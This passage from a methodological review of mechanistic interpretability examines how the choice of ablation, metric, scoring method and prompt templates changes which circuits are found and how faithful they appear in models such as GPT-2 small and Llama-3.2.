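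The invented example of one attention head in GPT-2 small shows how easily the most frequent result can change. Seven of its 12 specifications supported the conclusion that the head contributes to the task, but only one of the four with resample ablation did. If the researcher had listed three kinds of corrupted prompt for resampling instead of one, and all three had given the same results, only nine of 20 specifications would support the conclusion. The majority would then be against it, even though the head is the same. The modal share and the flip rate therefore describe a list of specifications, and how meaningful they are depends on what is in the list.

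Hall and colleagues recommend treating any result that occurs even once as possible. This avoids the illusion, but a single bad specification can widen the range of possible answers without limit. The approach also rarely gives researchers the firm conclusion that they and journal editors want.

### One model with two correct circuits

In interpretability, the choice of ablation can change the estimand. A clear demonstration comes from a model whose workings are fully known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr model called X-Proportion, which outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x at every position. For the input "x a x b", the output at the last position should be 2/4 = 0.5.

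The model has two layers with one attention head each, but it does not use the first head or the second MLP block. The rest works as follows:

1. The first MLP block marks each token as an x or not, giving 1, 0, 1, 0.
2. The second head receives these marks.
3. The head also has a direct connection, or edge, from the input. This edge carries the identity and the position of each token, but the head uses only the positions (1, 2, 3, 4), which it needs in order to know which tokens to count.
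4. The head averages the marks up to the current position and sends 0.5 to the output.

Suppose a researcher uses resample ablation to test whether the edge from the input to the head belongs in the circuit, and replaces what the edge carries with what it carries for "b x a a". The identities are now wrong, but the head doesn't use them. The positions are still 1, 2, 3, 4, as they are for every input of this length. The output remains 0.5, so the edge is unnecessary.

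With zero ablation, the researcher replaces everything on the edge with zeros. This removes the positions as well as the identities, so the head no longer has the information that determines which tokens to count. The output is then wrong, which means the edge is necessary.

Mean ablation would give the same result as resampling if the researcher averaged separately at each position, because a quantity that never varies equals its own average.

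Both answers are correct. Under resampling, the circuit consists of the parts that handle information which differs between inputs. Under zero ablation, it also includes the parts that supply constants. Testing more inputs would not remove this difference, so the researcher has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task.

This had already caused a mistake when Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested three automatic methods of circuit discovery on the model. All three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the study compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, so they appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and compared the results of all three with the resampling circuit, which all three recovered perfectly.

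Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the IOI task. Before GPT-2 small can choose between "Mary" and "John", some mechanism in it must establish that a name comes next. This information is the same for every IOI prompt, so mean ablation preserves it, while zero ablation can destroy it. Researchers would therefore use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include that mechanism, and mean ablation if they take it for granted. In a trained model, constant and varying information are unlikely to separate this cleanly, and experiments are needed to measure how much the two methods differ.

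### Sorting the interpretability axes

Del Giudice and Gangestad's scheme can classify the usual choices in interpretability. The placements below assume a typical claim, that certain components carry out a certain task.

| Axis | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of names or prompts from fixed templates | Equivalent | Every draw estimates the same average |
| Slightly higher or lower cut-off for keeping a component | Equivalent | The claim rarely depends on the weakest components |
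| Zero ablation, or mean or resample ablation | Not equivalent | Zero ablation also removes constants |
| Noising or denoising | Not equivalent | One tests necessity, the other sufficiency |
| Ablating nodes or edges | Not equivalent | The test should match the way the researcher defined the circuit |
| All token positions or specific ones | Not equivalent | Same reason |
| Logit difference or KL divergence | Not equivalent | One compares two names, the other the whole output |
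| Averaging before or after dividing | Not equivalent | A ratio of averages is not an average of ratios |
| Mean or resample ablation | Uncertain | They remove similar information but can have different effects |
| Prompt templates | Uncertain | The task rarely has an agreed boundary |
| Type and size of dictionary | Uncertain | No variant is best for every purpose |
| Layer | Uncertain | It depends on whether the claim is about one layer or the whole model |

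Different cut-offs are equivalent only if the change is small and the claim is modest. If Wang and colleagues had kept seven or nine backup heads, they could still have said that backup heads copy the name, but not that the circuit has 26 heads.

Noising and denoising can give opposite answers even when both are done correctly. If two heads can each copy the name on their own, corrupting one in a clean run doesn't change the answer, because the other can still copy the name. Restoring one in a corrupted run brings back the right answer. Each head is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and an average of the two results would describe neither property.

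The order of averaging and dividing also changes the question. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 0.5) = 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Averaging first measures how much of the total effect the circuit recovers, while dividing first gives every prompt equal weight, including those on which the model barely prefers the right name.

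The choice between mean ablation and resample ablation is the hardest to classify. If a is the activation of one component and f is everything the model does with it afterwards, mean ablation gives f(average of a), while resampling over many prompts gives the average of f(a). The two would be equal if f were linear, but transformers are not linear, and nobody can say in advance how much that matters for a particular component. The average activation may also be one the model never produces on a real prompt. Current theory does not justify calling the two methods equivalent or calling either one inferior.

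Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running a separate multiverse for each combination of uncertain options. Four uncertain axes with two options each make 16 multiverses. Rohrer and colleagues point out that this means more work for the researcher and the reader.

### Several right answers to one question

Fixing the estimand does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. They tested whether only one explanation meets the standards of mechanistic interpretability, using networks small enough to list every candidate.

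One of the networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to compute XOR. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's usual strategies. In the first, the researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it. A circuit is judged by its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the network's. Many circuits had an error of zero, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

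In the second strategy, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for it in the network. To test a match, they change an intermediate value in the algorithm to what it would be for another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms for XOR, and each matched perfectly in several places in the network.

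More data would not rule out any of the perfect circuits, because XOR has only four possible inputs and these circuits are right on all of them. The conflicts are also real, since the explanations differ on which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it. Other kinds of non-uniqueness are harmless. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adding an idle variable to a faithful circuit always gives another faithful circuit.

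*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates non-identifiability, where there is no single θ to find, from three other problems that people tend to group together as fragility. Two of them are terms in the equation above, with estimation error as e(s) and a mismatch between estimand and claim as θ(s) − θ. The third is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Non-identifiability sometimes arises because the data leave several explanations open, and a stricter limit on what counts as an explanation can help. In other cases the network itself has several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour, and researchers need more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

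This makes both disagreement and agreement across a multiverse harder to interpret. If different discovery settings produce different circuits, each circuit may be a correct answer to the same question. If all the settings produce the same circuit, they may share a bias toward it while equally good circuits go undetected.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond toy networks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits, and that methods that make networks sparser were only weakly associated with uniqueness. This suggests that unique circuits may be less likely in large models, though the networks it tested were small too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in trained language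 models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Makou and colleagues also report signs of non-identifiability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They think their different circuits do the same job, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that its circuits are not interchangeable. Resolving this disagreement depends on experiments with prompts and data.

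### Claims that do not name their method

The objection about estimands assumes that the original claim had a definite estimand, and many claims do not. "These heads carry out the IOI task" does not specify mean ablation, prompts with three unrelated names, or the logit difference. A reader will reasonably expect it to hold under any sensible way of removing the other heads. If it holds under mean ablation but fails under resampling, that is evidence against the claim as stated, even though the two methods measure different things.

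Social scientists have met the same problem. *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates* (Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2025) discusses a project that asked many analysts whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Some analysts apparently looked for a simple association and others for the causal effect of racial bias. Their results differed partly because the question was vague, and anyone reading just one of their papers would not have known that.

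Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, provide some evidence that vagueness is common in interpretability. They checked whether ten prominent papers stated the assumptions under which their evidence would establish their causal claims. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four stated none. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field. They also had two people code 30 papers, but from little more than titles and abstracts, which were unlikely to show whether the full text had a section on assumptions.

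The reply justifies using a multiverse to show that a claim is too broad, but not averaging over ablations to find out how important a head "really" is. Researchers can respond by showing that the claim holds under the other ablation methods, or by narrowing it, for example to "these heads recover 87% of the logit difference when mean ablation removes the rest". Once the claim is narrowed this way, a different result under zero ablation no longer counts against it. Different results with other templates or another random draw of prompts still do, unless the claim specifies those too.

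## Experiments that vary the ablation and the metric

Researchers measure how much results differ between methods by keeping the trained model and the task fixed while changing how they disable or score the components.

### One circuit, several scores

Miller and colleagues took the IOI circuit as Wang and colleagues had published it and measured its faithfulness again in other ways, always ablating what lay outside it. Wang and colleagues had got 87% by applying mean ablation to nodes and distinguishing between token positions. Miller and colleagues tried the alternative to each choice:

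- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, gave lower scores.

When edges were ablated at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit alone usually preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this combination comes closest to testing their claim. Miller and colleagues argue that a team seeing this score would have trusted the circuit less and might have included different edges.

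The number of prompts used to compute the mean also mattered. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template, and the faithfulness score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more, presumably because a mean over a few prompts still reflects the particular names in them. A larger sample is better here, so a multiverse analysis should not include small and large samples as equally good options.

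Scores were also much higher when Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged. Some algebra shows why. Let Mᵢ be the full model's logit difference on prompt i, and Fᵢ the circuit's. Averaging first gives

ΣFᵢ / ΣMᵢ = Σ wᵢ × (Fᵢ / Mᵢ), where wᵢ = Mᵢ / ΣMⱼ

This is also an average of the percentages for each prompt, but with weights that shrink as Mᵢ does. Dividing first removes these weights, so a single prompt where Mᵢ is close to zero can dominate the score. Take two prompts:

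| | Full model | Circuit | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 10,100% |

Averaging first gives 5.01/5.01 = 100%, and dividing first gives (80% + 10,100%)/2 = 5,090%. The circuit is off by 1 on both prompts, but the errors cancel in the first score, and the second score depends almost entirely on a prompt where the model had hardly any preference. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the model on average can fail to match it on many individual prompts.

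Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. One of them helps Pythia 2.8B, a larger language model, recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they applied mean ablation to the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, as often as if it were guessing. With resample ablation, neither the fully ablated model nor the circuit was ever right. The replacement activations came from prompts about an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one.

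### Different settings, different circuits

Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed, so their results cannot show whether other methods would have led to a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the circuit search under different settings.

They used edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation to activation patching. Exact patching needs separate runs for each edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. EAP instead estimates the effect of replacing an edge's activation a from the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes as a changes:

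effect ≈ (a on the corrupted prompt − a on the clean prompt) × gradient

The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly. A variant called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs or activations. The researcher then combines each edge's scores across prompts and selects edges for the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues compared seven settings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. These results are for the Greater-Than task, in which the model should complete a year with a later one. Overlap is each circuit's Jaccard similarity to the median circuit of the seven, and error is how often the circuit and the full model disagree.

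| Scoring method | Combined by | Replacement | Edges | Overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted | 23 | 0.417 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted | 17 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted | 10 | 0.086 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean at each position | 33 | 0.298 | 0.41 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
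| Gradient at the two ends only | Sum | Corrupted | 16 | 0.419 | 0.20 |

The lowest overlap, 0.086, is between a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 that have three edges in common. Their sizes alone limit the overlap to less than 0.36, and their settings differ in both the replacement and the way of combining prompts. The table shows that the way of combining prompts mattered more. Changing only the replacement for the 28-edge circuit, from mean to corrupted, gives a 16-edge circuit. Its overlap with the 28-edge circuit is 0.571, or 16/28, so all 16 of its edges are among the 28. The 10-edge circuit can therefore share at most three edges with the 16-edge one, an overlap of at most 3/23 = 0.13. The settings for the 10-edge and 16-edge circuits differ only in using the median or the sum, so that choice alone changed most of the circuit.

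Six of the seven errors are 0.19 or 0.20. Many different circuits may match the model equally well, or circuits this small may do very little, so that the error depends mainly on what the researcher substitutes for the rest of the model. The results for other tasks and models make the second explanation plausible. On the IOI task, all five settings with corrupted activations have an error of 0.69, although their circuits range from 3 to 12 edges. In the version of the model without chat training, a 7-edge circuit and a 117-edge circuit both have an error of 0.64. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts hardly explains the model, so low overlap between such circuits does not show that good explanations conflict. Scoring an empty circuit would help distinguish the two explanations.

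GPT-2 small gives a cleaner test, with IOI errors between 0.10 and 0.14. On that model, EAP-IG on the inputs found the same 20 edges whether Méloux and colleagues used the sum or the median, and whether they used corrupted or mean activations. EAP-IG on the activations found five edges, only one of which was among the 20. So the same choice can matter a great deal in one model and not at all in another.

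Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also found that the scoring method has a large effect on the circuit. They compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal, on six tasks and five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 average between EAP-IG's own circuits for two different tasks.

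Méloux and colleagues also varied the strength of the corruption by adding random noise to the vectors for GPT-2 small's input tokens at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. Both the error and the overlap between circuits changed with the amplitude. The overlap between pairs of circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of around 0.2. Méloux and colleagues point out that changing the amplitude changes the question being asked, since the parts of a model that respond to a small disturbance may differ from those that respond to a large one. They recommend reporting results for a range of amplitudes.

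### Noise, replacement names and probabilities

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had already compared noise with a gentler corruption that replaces a key word with a similar one. In the IOI task, they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes a normal prompt with the opposite answer. They restored the clean output of one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

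When Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the correct name, replacement and noise each detected six of the 13 heads in the published circuit, but not the same six. Replacement detected one of the three Name Movers, and noise detected none. When they corrupted the first two names instead of the third, almost every method detected all three Name Movers.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never met in training. On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other name. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally direct the Name Movers' attention, they recovered the whole logit difference after replacement but only 49% of it after noise. Noise also made a helpful head look harmful. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but it gives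 a reason to prefer replacement wherever a similar word is available.

Their case against probability as a metric is stronger because it rests on arithmetic. Some heads work against the right answer, so restoring one should lower the probability of the correct name. After replacement, that probability was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. One of the two known negative heads caused a fall of 0.022 and went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor, and both heads were detected when it was used. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods discussed below, later followed their recommendation to use the logit difference.

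Zhang and Nanda also re-examined a well-known finding by Meng and colleagues (2022), who had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLP layers. For prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while replacement produced a peak only a fifth to a half as high. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacement gave the more concentrated result.

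### Trying to settle the choice by argument

If one ablation method were correct, the others would not belong in a multiverse. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson try to derive the correct method by asking how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They distinguish two ways ablation can harm performance. Deletion removes information the model needs, and only this effect shows how important the component was. Spoofing inserts misleading information, as when Miller and colleagues' replacement activations indicated the wrong sport.

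Optimal ablation replaces the component's activation with the constant that does the least harm. Let g(a) be the average loss on the task when the component always outputs a, where loss measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. The optimal constant, a*, is the value that minimizes g(a). Zero ablation gives g(0), mean ablation gives g(mean), and resampling from unrelated prompts gives the average of g(a) over many values of a. None of these can be lower than g(a*), because no value of g, and so no average of its values, is below its minimum. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra harm from the other methods must come from spoofing.

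Li and Janson search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. On the IOI task, for the median component in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 11% of that from zero ablation. Their argument implies that most of the loss measured with the usual methods comes from spoofing.

Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit looks fairly close to the best possible under optimal ablation, but far from it under the other methods. With optimal ablation, the best circuit Li and Janson could find with the same number of edges had a loss 29% lower. With the other methods, they found smaller circuits whose loss was 84% to 85% lower.

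The proof is sound, but it settles the choice of ablation only for researchers who accept the question it answers. Optimal ablation supplies any constant the task needs, so someone who wants the circuit to include the parts that supply constants, as in the X-Proportion example, would still choose zero ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation to activation patching for a different reason. In one of its tasks, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so patching between them leaves the name in place and misses the part of the circuit that copies it.

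Later work has not settled the matter either. *MIB* (2025) searched for circuits with EAP using three kinds of ablation and measured how far the circuits' faithfulness was from perfect, averaged over many circuit sizes. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the distance was 0.03 with activations from corrupted prompts, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. In Qwen-2.5, the three distances were close together, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. However, *MIB* scored every circuit with activations from corrupted prompts, which favours circuits found the same way. It also used a simplified version of optimal ablation, because learning the constants together with the circuit took too much computation.

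### Which findings survive a change of method

Some findings do not depend on the ablation method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how a model continues a list of sums in which every answer is one too high. Removing certain heads made the model always give the ordinary sum, whether by zero ablation, mean ablation or a method tailored to each prompt. Li and Subramani used zero ablation to show that removing one task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks harms other tasks about as much as its own. Their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

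In other cases the result depends on the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used corrupted activations to find circuits for completing Python documentation, then tested them with mean ablation. The circuits' accuracy was 0.92 in one Llama model but 0.00 in a larger Llama model and in a Gemma model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a smaller effect for IOI in GPT-2 small, where scores for a ranking based on ablating one head at a time ranged from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation.

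How much of the model researchers replace may explain part of this. Removing a few heads leaves most of the network running normally, but testing a small circuit by itself means replacing nearly everything else, so the replacement values have far more influence. The results in *Circuit Condensation* fit this explanation, since the circuits that held up under other methods generally kept most of the network.

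Makou and colleagues tested a small effect by changing the ablation method. They had searched for circuits that copy common or rare words, and found that the edges specific to one group of words helped slightly more with that group than with others. This advantage was significant in all five of their models with resample ablation, but in none with mean ablation, and it almost disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that it came from the resampling, but this is less certain given their own results. In the three largest models, the advantage was 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points with resampling and 4.8 to 6.9 points with mean ablation. The larger advantage with mean ablation was not significant, presumably because the measurements were noisier. With zero ablation, those models could hardly do the task, which left little room for any advantage to appear.

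Their comparison of nodes and edges is more convincing. They tested the edges shared by the circuits for all groups of words. Keeping every outgoing edge of the components involved, instead of only the shared edges, raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. A test of nodes can therefore make a set of edges look almost complete when it is not.

### What changing one choice at a time misses

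Many of these experiments change one choice at a time, which works if the effects of the choices add up. Zhang and Nanda report one result for all four combinations of two choices, so we can check whether they do. They asked whether GPT-2 XL recalls a fact about a subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", mainly at the subject's last token or at its middle tokens. The table gives the total effect at the last token divided by the total at the middle tokens.

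| | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, which gives a ratio of 1.74 and supports their claim that the last token matters most. Changing only the corruption raises the ratio to 4.33, and changing only the metric lowers it to 0.77, which reverses the claim. If the two changes multiplied the ratio independently, making both would give 1.74 × (4.33/1.74) × (0.77/1.74) = 1.92. The actual ratio is 1.22, so the claim still holds, but much more weakly than it would if the effects were independent.

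Changing one choice at a time from a fixed starting point covers a smaller share of the combinations as the number of choices grows. Miller and colleagues' six choices allow 384 combinations, and this method covers 12 of them.

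## Experiments that vary the prompts and the data

Changing the prompts can change the circuit a researcher finds, even when the ablation, the metric and the search method stay fixed. If the new prompts are another random draw from the same templates, the difference is only sampling error, but new templates may lead the model to do something different.

### Uneven edges and unstable circuits

Méloux and colleagues measured sampling error in the same study that compared seven search settings. They first used exact activation patching to measure the effect of single edges in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. Because exact patching involves no approximation, this spread comes from the model itself, in which an edge matters more for some prompts than for others. With EAP, the fast gradient-based approximation,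 the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

This spread need not make a circuit unstable, because researchers average each edge's score over many prompts. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √n, so if the standard deviation equals the mean, the error is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. An error that small won't remove a strong edge from the circuit. But where many edges have nearly equal scores around the search's cut-off, a small error determines which of them are included. Makou and colleagues found this pattern in their own circuits. Edges that appeared under only one condition mostly ranked near or beyond the cut-off on an independent measure of importance, while edges that appeared under every condition ranked well inside it.

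Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search with EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples of the original prompts, on freshly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits. In subject-verb agreement (SVA), the model must choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrase |
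|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
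| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

If two circuits of equal size share a fraction f of their edges, their overlap is f/(2 − f). An overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, and an overlap of 0.8 means about 89%. The paraphrase average leaves out SVA, whose prompts Méloux and colleagues considered too simple to paraphrase. On the five rows with all three numbers, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

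Bootstrapping changed the circuits much more than fresh data did, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should, in theory, differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. Méloux and colleagues infer that specific edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But their results suggest that the datasets also differed in some other way, such as their size or the type of prompt. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from fresh data. The bootstrap circuits may therefore overlap less partly because they reproduce the model's behavior less well.

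Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only SVA in GPT-2 small passes, and its circuit is a single edge under nearly all their settings. A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. Two circuits of 7 edges that differ in one edge have an overlap of 6/8 = 0.75 and fail, while two circuits of 20 edges can differ in two and still pass with 18/22 = 0.82.

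Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the instability to how the scoring method EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's activation, but all of that change may occur in one of the steps between the corrupted and the clean input. Suppose there are two steps, with gradients of 4 and 0, and the activation changes by 0 in the first step and by 1 in the second. EAP-IG gives 1 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in that step, which gives (4 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0. Zero is the better answer because the metric did not respond when the activation changed.

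CEAP and EAP-IG were both tested on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's but were not consistently more faithful.

Makou and colleagues report a more serious problem with EAP-IG. They mainly used Conmy and colleagues' ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the output after each removal. In all but the smallest of their five models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG ranks edges separately, so the edges it selects may not connect into a working path. The low overlaps in the bootstrap experiment may therefore reflect this family of methods more than circuits in general.

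### Templates that lead to different circuits

Wu and colleagues also looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 SVA prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

The templates differ in which noun the verb must agree with, as well as in wording. The verb must agree with the last noun in "The teachers the parent" but with the first in "The teacher from the parents". A model can solve the first prompt by reading the word just before the verb, but to solve the second it must carry information past another noun. This may be why the groups share so few edges.

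In one example, Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits of two prompts. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong form. With only the circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and", the wrong form's probability was 0.224 higher. Wu and colleagues conclude that this circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction. But a circuit that did nothing would probably also make the wrong form more likely, because everything outside the circuit carried activations from the corrupted prompt, which calls for the other verb form. The opposite swap worked fairly well. The correct form's probability was 0.257 higher, compared with 0.353 in the full model.

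Almost no overlap is the extreme case, and Wu and colleagues found more overlap in small models trained on code, including some in which training had set most of the weights to zero. The average overlap between templates was 0.21 to 0.38 for closing a quotation with the right kind of mark and 0.32 to 0.45 for a task about "else" and "elif". These circuits contained about 5.2% of all edges, so two random sets of that size would overlap by only 0.027. The templates shared many edges but far from all of them, and sparse training did not merge their circuits.

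*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studies single IOI prompts with a method that uses no corrupted prompts. To find which contributions from earlier components make an attention head attend where it does, the method removes the strongest contributions until the head's attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the components that made those contributions. Franco and colleagues call each contribution a signal, which has both a source and a direction in activation space.

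The prompts came in 15 wordings, each with the names in both orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller groups based on wording. In a multilingual model, they grouped first by name order and then by language.

GPT-2 small uses the same Name Mover Head for both name orders, but the head receives different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, as in the example with John and Mary, several heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer comes first, that signal does not help, and the Name Mover Head relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. A language model wrote these labels, and only 63% of those for GPT-2 small passed a test of whether they fitted the signal better than chance, so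 their exact wording may be unreliable. The evidence that the signals differ does not depend on the labels.

### Why paraphrasing seems harmless

Wu and colleagues present their result as an explanation of why paraphrased prompts can produce dramatically different circuits. This conflicts less than it seems to with Méloux and colleagues' result, in which paraphrasing had the smallest effect, on average, of the three changes they tested.

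SVA is the task with almost no overlap between templates, and Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase it. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they found an overlap of 0.89 under paraphrase, which agrees with Franco and colleagues' finding that wording hardly matters in that model. Name order does matter, but a paraphrase can leave it unchanged.

The studies also compare different kinds of circuits. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges, while Wu and colleagues and Franco and colleagues found circuits for single prompts. Averaging can completely hide differences between templates. Suppose a model uses ten edges for one template and ten others for another, and every dataset contains both templates in equal numbers. A search that keeps the 20 strongest edges will find the same 20 in every dataset, so the overlap between datasets is 1 even though the overlap between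 templates is 0.

Franco and colleagues also compare circuits more strictly. They count two edges as the same only if both carry a signal in the same direction, so they can find differences between circuits that look identical under EAP-IG.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models. Pythia-160M, which Méloux and colleagues did not test, seems sensitive to wording. In their results, the paraphrase overlap for Greater-Than was 0.64 in one Llama model and 0.85 in its chat-trained version, so the effect varies even between closely related models.

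Wu and colleagues argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because a task can take any number of templates. But if the templates fall into a few groups, as they did for SVA in GPT-2 small, a few circuits might cover most prompts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to tell in advance which templates belong together, so the choice of template remains uncertain. Pooling templates is also risky, because the pooled circuit may be one that the model uses on no single prompt.

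### A ceiling for overlap

Whether an overlap of 0.6 between the circuits for the original and paraphrased prompts is high or low depends on how much two circuits overlap when the wording stays the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports this same-wording overlap alongside its paraphrase check.

One study examines how language models rate texts on a scale from 1 to 5. It measures the stability of a circuit by splitting the examples at random into halves, finding the 100 strongest edges in each half, and computing the overlap, averaged over ten splits. The study treats this split-half overlap as an effective ceiling, since changing the prompt should not normally produce more agreement than changing only the examples.

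Then they change the prompt in two ways. The milder change rewords the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The larger one also rephrases the question and renames labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table shows the overlaps for the 100 strongest edges.

| Model | Rating task | Split-half ceiling | Reworded | Reworded and relabelled |
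|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Similarity | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entailment | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Similarity | 77% | 59% | 46% |
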